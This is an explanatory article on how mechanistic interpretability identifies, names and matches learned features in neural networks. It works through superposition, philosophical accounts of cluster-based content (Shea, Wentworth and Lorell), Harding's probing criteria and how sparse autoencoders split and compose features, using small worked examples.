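# How learned features in neural networks are identified, named and matched across models

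## What is a learned feature, and what does it take to identify one?

A learned feature is a unit inside a trained neural network that researchers treat as representing one property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or the language of a sentence. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. The finished network comes with no list of features, so researchers have to work one out from the numbers it produces. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. Researchers do not agree on what a feature is, which makes it harder to say when they have found one.

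### Activation vectors, directions and cosine similarity

A neural network processes its input in successive layers. Each layer contains many units called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons produces a vector of 512 numbers, which is a point in a 512-dimensional space called the activation space.

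Suppose that a layer of three neurons outputs (0, 0, 0) for the word "man", (2, 2, 1) for "king", (1, −2, 2) for "woman" and (3, 0, 3) for "queen". The "queen" vector is the sum of the "king" and "woman" vectors. A natural interpretation is that the layer has one direction for royalty, (2, 2, 1), and another for femaleness, (1, −2, 2), and that "queen" combines both. A direction is a fixed vector whose orientation matters but whose length does not. The output (4, 4, 2) points in the same direction as (2, 2, 1) and would represent twice as much royalty.

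To measure the royalty in an activation vector, one first shrinks (2, 2, 1) to length one, which gives (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). One then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. "King" and "queen" both come out at 3 and "woman" at 0. Cosine similarity uses the same sum of products to compare any two vectors *a* and *b*, but divides it by both their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

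Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It is 0 for "king" and "woman", and 9 / (3 × 4.24), or about 0.71, for "king" and "queen".

Real networks show something similar. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from a well-known finding about word embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the general idea as

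*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *x* is an activation vector, each *d*ᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of a feature, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the amount of that feature in *x*, and *b* is a constant. For "queen" in the invented layer, both amounts are 3 and *b* is zero.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

No neuron in that layer represents only royalty. The first one outputs 2 for "king" and 1 for "woman", so it mixes two properties. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons seem to be typical of language models, although Barez and colleagues cite recent findings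 that the neurons in some wide inner layers are easier to interpret.

One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can be slightly off, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own also appears faintly active.

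*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number when present, and the second subtracts 1. A positive result means the first feature is present, and a negative result means the second is. Decoding fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder recovers at most half of that variance, however rare the features are. Three features can similarly share a plane, with their directions 120° apart, but if all three are present at equal strength they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input that contains none of them.

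Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

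It is less clear whether this accounts for the polysemantic neurons in large models. In the invented layer, the two feature directions are at right angles, so they don't overlap, and rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron. The layer therefore has polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe another way this can happen. In their example, a network has a single on-off neuron and must distinguish four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction error (cross-entropy) is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours firing for two. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. A polysemantic neuron is therefore good evidence that the neuron is the wrong unit to give a single label,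 but much weaker evidence of superposition.

### Competing definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not confident in any. The first counts every function of the input as a feature. This is too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The second includes only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical structure that nobody has yet described, even though a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on it. For their paper, they settled on defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is "slightly circular".

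Other uses of "feature" are at least as common. Bricken and colleagues use it for a direction that belongs to a basic set from which more complex directions can be made. Researchers who liken interpretability to decompiling software mean a computational primitive, a variable in the algorithm that the network carries out. Barez and colleagues count any geometric structure in activation space as a feature, provided that its activity predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to that concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes these differences to a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

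The four words from the invented layer show how much these definitions can differ. Suppose the network has to supply a pronoun and a form of address for each word.

- If any property of the input counts, "royal" and "female" are features, but so are "is the word queen" and "royal or female", and the list has no end.
- If a feature is a direction, geometry alone does not settle which ones qualify. (3, 0, 3) is a direction just as (2, 2, 1) is.
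- If a feature is a computational primitive, the answer depends on the next layer. That layer may use royalty to select the form of address and femaleness to select the pronoun, which makes two features. It may also hold a separate response for each word, which makes four.
- If a feature is whatever a large enough network would give a neuron to, "queen" may well qualify, but nobody can check without training that network.

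Whether there are two primitives or four is hard to settle even by experiment. An experimenter can add the female direction to "king" and watch the output change, but the sum is the vector for "queen", so both accounts predict the same result. Their predictions can differ only for vectors that none of the four words produces.

Part of the confusion arises because "feature" can mean either the vehicle of a representation, the internal item that carries information, or its content, the thing represented. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow this distinction from the philosophy of mind in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. For example, a direction can be the vehicle for the content "royalty". Identifying which contents a network represents is therefore a separate question from finding where it represents them. The distinction does not settle whether there are two primitives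 or four, though. Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be a single true decomposition, and would judge each one by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Bricken and colleagues likewise left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, tried to choose units by measurement. Their first criterion, fidelity, is the share of the variation in activation vectors that a set of candidate units can reproduce. Their second, stability, concerns whether the candidates remain distinguishable from one another. If at most *K* units are active at once, the overlap between any two must be below 1/(2*K* − 1), which is 0.2 for three active units. They adjust the measure of overlap to the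 geometry of the network's own activations, so neurons can fail the test even though their axes are at right angles. Neurons scored high on fidelity and low on stability. Hu and colleagues also tested units from published sparse autoencoders, which tended to score low on fidelity and high on stability. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large set. A variant that Hu and colleagues trained scored above 98% on stability in all eight settings they tested, with fidelity between about 86% and 97%.

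Passing both tests makes it possible for a unit to have a single meaning, but does not guarantee that it has one or that people have a word for it. When Hu and colleagues compared their units with HowNet, a database in which experts break concepts down into elementary meanings, only a small subset of units matched a whole elementary meaning. More often, an elementary meaning was split across several units from different layers.

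Even with an agreed definition, evidence for a feature comes in different strengths. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim:

1. The activation vector carries some information about the property.
2. A decoder of a stated kind can recover the property's value accurately.
3. Researchers have recovered the direction itself, apart from its sign, its length and its place in the list.
4. The recovered features can replace the activation vector without changing the model's behaviour.
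5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. The account predicts the results of experiments to which nobody fitted it.

The third level is identification in the strict sense. Success at the second level does not establish it or show that the network uses the property. Shi and colleagues cite a result that a decoder can recover "A and B" for every pair of inputs from certain random networks, which have learned nothing. Success at the fifth level has limits too. Adding or subtracting one direction can push a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

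### Four tasks

In practice, the work involves four tasks. Researchers first extract candidate units from a large collection of activation vectors, now often with a sparse autoencoder. They then decide which candidates are distinct, because two candidates may represent the same feature and one may combine two features. They name each candidate, usually by having a person or a language model look at the inputs that activate it most and write a short label. Finally, they look for each candidate's counterpart in another model or in a later version of the same model.

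Each task takes the results of the earlier ones as given, and a mistake can pass through all of them unnoticed. Suppose that two teams decompose the invented layer. The first finds two units, royalty and femaleness. The second finds three, one each for "king", "woman" and "queen". Both sets reproduce every activation vector perfectly, and every label is accurate. If someone pairs the units by cosine similarity, royalty matches "king" and femaleness matches "woman", each with a score of 1, and "queen" is left over. If the teams had been studying two versions of a model, they might have reported that the second version had acquired a new feature, although the activation vectors were identical.

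Shi and colleagues collect errors of this kind from real models. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, one unit activates on words that begin with S but not on "short", which activates a more specific unit instead. The examples that activate the first unit most don't reveal this exception, so a label based on them will be too broad. Trying to name a candidate feature doesn't reliably expose a bad one either, because annotators found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as in those for neurons. A label that is right for a unit in one sparse autoencoder may not match any unit in the next, because the unit may not reappear after retraining. When researchers compared pairs of models, some units seemed exclusive to one model partly because of the comparison method's training objective.

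These errors matter to anyone who uses the results. A library of labels saves work only if the labels still fit after someone retrains the sparse autoencoder or updates the model. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a particular feature among the uses of a good decomposition, but if the feature fails to activate on some of the cases its label covers, people may wrongly conclude that those cases are absent. A developer who compares two versions of a model needs to know whether a feature found only in the newer one reflects a change in the model or is a chance result of the method used to find it.

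## Can a cluster of inputs fix what an internal state means?

Researchers who name a unit from the inputs that activate it assume that a set of inputs can show what an internal state means. Philosophers debated this assumption long before large language models, using networks small enough to examine in full. Some treated the cluster as the unit of meaning. A cluster is a group of inputs whose activation vectors lie close together in activation space, which philosophers call state space.

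### From single neurons to regions

Paul Churchland, a philosopher of mind, proposed a "state-space semantics" in which a concept is a region of activation space. He first tied the meaning of a point to its coordinates, so that each neuron contributed some small property. In 1998 he revised the proposal so that a point's content depended on its position relative to the other meaningful points and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore rejected this version too, partly because they doubted that it allowed two different networks to share the same content.

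NETtalk illustrates such regions. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained this network in 1987 to convert written text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech. They recorded the activation vector that each training input produced in the hidden layer, which lies between input and output. They paired each vector with its nearest neighbour, grouped the pairs with their nearest pairs, and continued until they had a tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants, with finer phonetic categories further down. In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Shea (2003) describes the outputs as standing for individual phonemes, so the vowel-consonant distinction was an intermediate step that was not part of the training target.

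### Shea's account

Other researchers used cluster analysis to explain how a network worked. Shea made the stronger claim, in the 2003 thesis and again in a 2007 article, that the clusters are the vehicles of content.

The usual alternative was to interpret each neuron by what its strongest inputs have in common. Shea objected that this often yields long disjunctions, such as "cat face or front of a car". It also makes the content of every activation vector depend on every neuron, so adding one neuron changes them all, and two networks that perform the same task seldom have the same contents. Worse, the method works just as well on an untrained network with random weights. Some inputs will always activate a given neuron more than others, but there is no reason to think that such a network's states mean anything.

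Clusters alone would not avoid that last problem, because a random network can preserve groupings already present in its inputs. Shea avoids it by counting only the training inputs that the trained network classifies correctly.

Shea wanted a unit of content to meet four requirements. It must abstract from particular activation vectors and connection weights, yet capture something that could be the mechanism by which the network performs its task. Other networks trained on the same task should be able to share it. It should also help explain how a network can respond correctly to inputs outside its training data.

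Clusters could plausibly fix what an internal state means because nearby activation vectors give the next layer similar values to compute with, whatever the weights are. If a new input lands in an old cluster, the rest of the network processes it much as it processed the training inputs there. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell also found that networks of different sizes can arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

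In the modest version of the proposal, the basic units are the vectors at the cluster centres, and every other activation vector is a mixture of them. In the radical version, all vectors in a cluster count as the same state, just as a computer treats every voltage between 0 and, say, 1.4 volts as a 0. Shea concedes that this comparison is inexact. If later layers respond to differences within a cluster, the radical version needs a second, finer level of description to capture them.

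A cluster does not have content merely by being a cluster. Shea attributes content only under four conditions:

1. The network correctly classifies some inputs that differ from those in the training set.
2. These new inputs fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training inputs.
3. They do so because they share some property with the training inputs.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

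When all four hold, a rule determines the cluster's content. The cluster represents the current input as having the property that the cluster's inputs share, that distinguishes them from inputs in the layer's other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent. A property is constitutively relevant if having it is part of having the output property, as being a vowel is part of being a short "e".

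The content is therefore a complete claim, such as "this sound is a vowel", and not a concept that could combine with others. This result is narrower than Churchland's. The content also depends on what the outputs mean, and in a trained classifier the outputs mean what the people who built it intended.

### A worked example

Suppose a small network reads a word one letter at a time and has to give each letter's sound. Its hidden layer has two neurons. After training, it gets the first six inputs in this table right. The last two are new.

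| Letter and word | Activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a in "cat" | (1, 5) | correct |
| e in "bed" | (2, 5) | correct |
| o in "dog" | (1, 4) | correct |
| t in "ten" | (5, 1) | correct |
| b in "bat" | (5, 2) | correct |
| y in "yes" | (4, 1) | correct |
| a in "hat" (new) | (1.5, 4.5) | correct |
| y in "gym" (new) | (4, 2) | wrong: the sound of y in "yes" |

The six training vectors form two clusters. Vectors in the same cluster are at most about 1.4 apart, and vectors in different clusters are at least 4.2 apart. The letters in the first cluster all stand for vowels. Their sounds are also all voiced, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate, but so are those of "b" and "y" in the second cluster, so voicing doesn't distinguish the two. Under Shea's rule, the first cluster represents that the sound is a vowel, and the second that it is a consonant. The "a" in "hat" falls in the vowel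 cluster and gets the right output, and the contents are supposed to explain this kind of success.

The "y" in "gym" is about 0.9 from the centre of the consonant cluster and 3.8 from the centre of the vowel cluster, so the hidden layer represents it as a consonant. The "y" is a vowel in this word, so the layer misrepresents it, and the network gives the wrong output as a result.

Misrepresentation is possible here only because Shea fixes the content on a limited set of inputs. If the consonant cluster stood for whatever activates it, it would stand for "consonant, or the y in 'gym'", and no input could fall in the wrong cluster. Theories that identify meaning with information must avoid the same problem. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense is factive, meaning that a state carries the information that something is so only if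 it is so. A state that represented only the information it carried could therefore never be mistaken.

### Words as pointers to clusters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made a similar proposal about words in 2008. He described everything in the world as a point in "thingspace", which has an axis for each property that things can vary in, such as weight or body temperature. Similar things form clusters, and a word like "bird" points to a cluster instead of abbreviating a definition. Shea's clusters consist of states inside a network rather than things in the world, but they would roughly correspond to Yudkowsky's if a learner's internal states group things much as thingspace does.

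John Wentworth and David Lorell formalized this picture in 2024. They started from the fact that children can learn a word from a few examples, sometimes from one. That would be impossible if a word could mean any function of what the child sees. An image of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible values, and singling out one yes-or-no function of the image would take that many bits of evidence. They concluded that there cannot be many candidate meanings, but it follows only that few candidates are likely. There could be countless unlikely ones, provided that the child and the speaker expect the same few.

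In the model, two agents called Alice and Bob each fit clusters to data before they hear any words. If the clusters barely overlap, about one named example per cluster is then enough to attach the words. For Alice and Bob to mean the same by a word, however, their clusters have to correspond. Wentworth and Lorell showed that they will if three assumptions hold:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about new data.
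- Once the cluster is known, a thing's measurements carry no further information about one another (mediation).
- Leaving out any one measurement loses no information about the cluster (redundancy).

A variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. In statistics, a latent variable is one that a model infers and does not observe directly. The last two assumptions need only hold approximately. As their errors shrink to zero, so does the upper bound on the uncertainty about one agent's cluster once the other's is known.

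Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers with four measurements each. Both agents described each cluster with one bell curve per measurement, but they started from different initial guesses. This method treats the measurements as independent within a cluster, so mediation holds in each agent's model by construction. To test redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell left out one measurement, which lost between 0.011 and 0.089 bits of information in Alice's model and between 0.004 and 0.177 in Bob's. The cluster variable had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, roughly that of a choice among three equally common groups. Knowing one agent's cluster left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, or 14% of the total.

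The agents agreed closely, but they had little room to differ because they used the same algorithm and the same four measurements. Wentworth and Lorell had no usable way to calculate how much goes wrong when the agents' predictions differ. They acknowledged that a full account would have to explain why two agents would choose the same measurements, and they thought the model was much too simple for most everyday words.

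Their sketch of a richer model starts with rigid objects such as teacups. Such an object keeps its shape, so an observer can recover its shape from many different moments and its movement from many different particles in it. Nouns would then point to clusters of shapes, and verbs such as "fall" to clusters of movements. The sketch does not specify which measurements of a shape the clustering should use, so the same gap remains at the level of shapes.

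### Several properties, one set of inputs

Even perfect agreement on a cluster would not settle what it represents. In the invented network, the three training inputs in the vowel cluster share more than their vowel sounds. Each is one of the letters a, e, i, o and u, and each is the middle letter of its word, while every input in the other cluster is a first letter. Shea's relevance condition plausibly excludes position, which has little to do with how a letter sounds. Letter identity is harder to exclude, since spelling affects pronunciation.

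Where we locate the network's error on the "y" in "gym" depends on what the clusters represent. If they represent kinds of sound, the hidden layer has misrepresented a vowel as a consonant. If they represent kinds of letter, the hidden layer has correctly represented "y" as a letter other than "a", "e", "i", "o" or "u", and the mistake comes later, when the network converts the letter to a sound.

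Shea considers a cruder version of the problem. Suppose one cluster contains only red samples and another only blue ones. Someone might propose that the first represents "red or blue or green or yellow" and the second "red or blue or green or purple". These two contents are different, and both fit all the samples. Shea replies that such disjunctions play no part in causal laws, so they are not candidates for content. This reply presupposes some account of which properties are natural, but Shea argues that philosophers need one anyway to explain why only some generalisations extend to new cases.

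The reply works against artificial disjunctions but less well against ordinary rival interpretations. "One of a, e, i, o and u" is a list, but the list matters in English spelling, and a network that reads text receives only letters as input.

Shea retells an unpublished story about a network that was trained to recognise photographs of camouflaged tanks and failed badly on a new batch. All the original pictures with tanks had been taken in the morning and those without in the afternoon, so the network had learned to respond to the light. Under Shea's conditions, it did not represent tanks, because its success did not extend to new inputs. It did not represent morning light either, because light has no causal bearing on whether a tank is present. Shea says only that the network was "sensitive" to the light. This restriction is awkward for anyone trying to find out what a network has wrongly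 learned, because the irrelevant property is the one they most need to name.

Natural latents do not solve the problem, and their redundancy guarantees that it arises. Because one can sort the flowers almost as well without any particular measurement, several different combinations of measurements pick out nearly the same flowers. Membership of the cluster therefore cannot show which combination a word or an internal state stands for.

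One response is that the state represents the kind of thing that explains why these properties go together, rather than any of the properties themselves. Shea mentions Ruth Millikan's account of such kinds. What we learn about one cat tends to hold for others because cats have a shared history, and a state could represent the kind "cat" without representing whiskers or tails in particular. This response works well for species of iris, but it does not help with vowel sounds and vowel letters, which are separate categories that happen to coincide in the six training words.

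In that case, the better remedy is to test more inputs. The "u" in "quit" is a vowel letter with a consonant sound. If the network pronounces it correctly and the activation vector for that "u" falls in the consonant cluster, then the clusters no longer separate vowel letters from consonant letters, and the interpretation in terms of sounds fits better. More inputs cannot help if the two properties always occur together.

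### Where a cluster ends

In practice, the boundaries of clusters depend on how one measures distance. Suppose that four inputs produce the activation vectors (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The nearest pairs are the two vectors that begin with 0 and the two that begin with 3. Now triple the second neuron's output and divide its weights to the next layer by three. The next layer receives the same input as before, so the network behaves identically. But the vectors are now (0, 0), (0, 6), (3, 0) and (3, 6), so the clusters have changed, and the nearest pairs are the two vectors that end in 0 and the two that end in 6.

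Shea holds that clusters need only the relative distances within one activation space, not an absolute scale. In this example, though, the rescaling changed the relative distances. Shea also suggests an optional refinement, which is to measure distances by the difference they make to the next layer's response. The rescaling leaves that measure unchanged, which suggests that the refinement should not be optional.

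To draw the boundaries between clusters, Shea would look for places where a small change in the activation vector makes a large difference downstream, but would also consider which division allows simple contents. A cluster's boundaries then depend partly on its meaning. Shea accepts this, arguing that theories of the vehicles and of their contents have to develop together, but it weakens the idea that one can first find the units and then name them.

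The groupings a researcher finds also depend on the choice of inputs. Shea uses the training inputs to find the important regions of activation space, then describes those regions by internal properties alone. This is reasonable for a classifier with a fixed training set. With a language model, a researcher must choose a sample from an enormous range of texts, and a sample of computer code may show groupings that a sample of novels does not.

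Clusters can also be nested. In 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word, and its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for humans from words for animals. An activation vector for "woman" would lie in the noun, animate and human clusters. Shea treats this as an advantage because one state can then represent several levels of a hierarchy, but it also means that an input does not always belong to just one cluster.

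In a thesis on representation in neural networks, Townsend (2023) compares clusters with two alternatives. One is polytopes, which are flat-sided regions of activation space. The other is structural resemblance, in which content depends on similarity of structure rather than membership of a group.

### Typical members

Shea argues that a cluster's typical members, the inputs nearest its centre, do not determine its content. People classify typical examples faster and more accurately, and so do some networks. This can happen simply because a new input that closely resembles the training examples is more likely to fall in the right cluster, so the network is more likely to classify it correctly. The effect requires no stored prototype and does not change what the cluster represents.

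The difference between typicality and membership is clearest for concepts with exact definitions. People may find 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, but both are odd. Similarly, the "y" in "gym" is an unusual vowel but still a vowel. If the vowel cluster's content were "resembles the 'a' in 'cat'", the network would have made no mistake about the "y".

### Information, use and misrepresentation

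A cluster can also be clear without affecting the output. If the invented network had a third neuron that was active for vowels and silent for consonants, but whose outgoing weights were all zero, it would sharpen the separation between the clusters without changing the pronunciation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes the claim that a property is decodable from the claim that later computation uses it.

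Shea foresaw a relevant experiment, which would subtract from every activation vector its component in the direction of a cluster. If the cluster plays the role Shea attributes to it, the network's accuracy should drop to chance on inputs that used to fall in the cluster and stay largely unchanged on others. Where a vector combines several components, the network should behave as though only the subtracted one were missing. For example, if the network had treated an animal as hairy, a pet and docile, it would now treat the animal as just hairy and a pet.

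Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, developed tests of this kind in much more detail, and they do not require clusters. Harding treats the whole pattern of activation vectors across a task's inputs as the vehicle of representation. The pattern represents a property if it satisfies three criteria.

**Information.** The pattern has to carry information about the property. To test this, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation vector, and check it on inputs that it has not seen. The information that the vectors *h* carry about a property *Z* is

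*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once the vector is known. A probe's expected prediction error (cross-entropy) is never smaller than that remainder. A sufficiently low error therefore guarantees a certain amount of information.

The network has to **use** that information for its task. The test is to alter the activation vector so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using it. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", its performance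 may have fallen, but not in a way that suggests it was using that information.

**Misrepresentation** requires that the state can be wrong. To test this, the experimenter moves the probes' predictions towards the true value and checks whether the output improves. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, a language model from Google, classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, correcting the internal state to "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

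All three tests apply to the invented network. A simple probe subtracts the second number from the first. The result is −3 or −4 for the training vowels and 3 or 4 for the training consonants. For the new "a" in "hat", it is −3, which correctly marks the letter as a vowel. To test use, one can replace both numbers with their average, turning (1, 5) into (3, 3). This removes the difference but preserves the sum, in case the network uses the sum for something else. If the network then no longer clearly distinguishes vowels from consonants, it was using the difference. To test misrepresentation, one can change the vector for the "y" in "gym" from (4, 2) to (2, 4) and see whether the pronunciation improves.

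An improvement would show that the state affected the error, but not whether the state represents sounds or letters. On either interpretation, moving the vector into the vowel cluster makes the later layers treat it as a vowel. If the state represents sounds, the experimenter corrected a false state, whereas if it represents letters, the experimenter introduced a false state that happened to compensate for a bad pronunciation rule.

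Harding acknowledges that real experiments fall short of the ideal. The tests refer to every probe that could plausibly mimic how later layers decode the property, and identifying those probes is an open problem. Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample. The tests also require other properties to stay unchanged, but one activation vector carries many at once. Removing information about whether a noun is singular or plural might also scramble the model's analysis of the sentence, and it would then be unclear which change caused the error. Experimenters can train a probe for each of the most likely confounding properties, or compare the results with those of random changes of the same size, but neither method covers a property that nobody has thought of.

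The misrepresentation criterion has drawn the most disagreement. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that mutual information provides no standard by which a state could be wrong on its own terms. A language model may be predicting the next token well even where an outside interpreter sees an error. Harding supplies a standard by stipulating a task and a measure of success, so whether a state misrepresents depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that tying explanations to one task sacrifices too much generality. It would also drop misrepresentation from the criteria, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain success or failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant for identifying beliefs.

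It is reasonable to drop the requirement that a state can go wrong from the definition, since a state that carries information and affects the output usually can. The experiment is still worth keeping because tests of use concentrate on cases where the network succeeds, while correcting a state directly tests whether it caused a particular failure.

Harding allows that when every attempt to vary one property without the other fails, it may be genuinely indeterminate which of the two the network represents. The philosopher Egan goes further in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, arguing that the variables that correlate with an internal state help to determine its content but are not the content itself, which also depends on what the theorist wants to explain. The relation between the state and those variables is still objective. On this view, a developer trying to fix the pronunciation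 of "gym" has good reason to describe the cluster by sound, while someone studying how the network handles spelling has good reason to describe it by letter.

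## How does a sparse autoencoder decide what counts as one feature?

Shea and Egan disagree about what a group of inputs represents, but both start from inputs that someone has already grouped. In work on large language models, a sparse autoencoder usually does the grouping. It rebuilds activation vectors from a set of directions. Each direction, together with the rule for when to use it, is called a latent, and researchers treat latents as candidate features. Training adjusts the latents to reduce a particular error, without a separate definition of a feature, so that error determines what counts as one feature.

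### The algorithm

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x* from a fixed place in a network, such as the output of one layer, and processes it in three steps.

1. The encoder computes a score for each latent. It multiplies the entries of *x* by that latent's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant.
2. An activation rule turns the scores into activations *f*ᵢ(*x*). Most of these are zero, and none is negative.
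3. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction *d*ᵢ by its activation, adds up the results and adds a constant vector. The sum is the reconstruction *x̂*.

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants over a large number of activation vectors (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues) to reduce the loss:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Researchers really want to limit the number of active latents, known as L0. But Barez and colleagues explain that a tiny change in the weights almost never changes this count, so the training procedure couldn't use a penalty on it to work out how to adjust the weights.

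The L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute for counting active latents. An autoencoder could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one. The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose that *x* lies along one latent's direction with strength 3, and that λ is 1. The loss is then (3 − *f*)² + *f*, where *f* is the latent's activation, and it is lowest at *f* = 2.5, not 3.

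Newer activation rules avoid this shrinkage. The table applies the main ones to four latents with scores of 3, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5.

| Rule | Activations | What controls the number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 3, 1.2, 0.4, 0 | λ, indirectly |
| TopK with *k* = 2 | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 | *k*, a maximum for each input |
| BatchTopK with *k* = 2 | depend on the other inputs in the batch | *k*, an average over the batch |
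| JumpReLU with thresholds of 1 | 3, 1.2, 0, 0 | a learned threshold for each latent and a penalty on the count |

The researcher also chooses the dictionary size, the total number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Barez and colleagues report that TopK autoencoders commonly allow 32 to 150 active latents.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss does not refer to meaning. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, an illustrated introduction by Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), features get their labels only after training, when the boundaries between them are already set.

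### K-means as a limiting case

K-means clustering, an older way of grouping vectors, makes it easier to see what a sparse autoencoder adds. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps. This reduces the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, which equals the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder in which one latent is active on each input, its activation is always 1, and directions can have any length. The centre *c* nearest to *x* is the one with the highest value of *x* · *c* − |*c*|²/2, which is a weighted sum plus a constant, as in a sparse autoencoder's encoder.

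A sparse autoencoder relaxes two of the restrictions of k-means clustering. First, a latent's activation can vary in strength, so (2, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 2) can belong to the same latent even though they are far apart. The grouping therefore depends more on direction than on distance. Second, several latents can be active at once, so groups can overlap. K-means puts each input in a single cluster, whereas a sparse autoencoder could describe the word "woman" with separate latents for nouns, animate things and humans. Whether training produces such latents depends on the loss.

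### Composition and splitting

In the invented layer for "king", "woman" and "queen", a dictionary with one latent for royalty and one for femaleness uses activations of 3 for "king", 3 for "woman" and 3 + 3 for "queen", for a total of 12. Adding a third latent just for "queen" keeps the reconstruction equally good but replaces the two activations for "queen" with a single one of 4.24, which lowers the total to 10.24. The L1 loss is therefore lower with the third latent, if the dictionary has room for it. Under TopK, the third latent is necessary if only one latent can be active at a time, but superfluous if two can. Different settings alone could therefore explain why the two research teams disagreed about whether "queen" was a feature.

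*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect with coloured shapes. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six latents, and a blue square activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. Researchers call this feature composition.

In a related effect called feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in a dictionary of 512 latents. A dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that the strings it fired on decoded to ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 latents.

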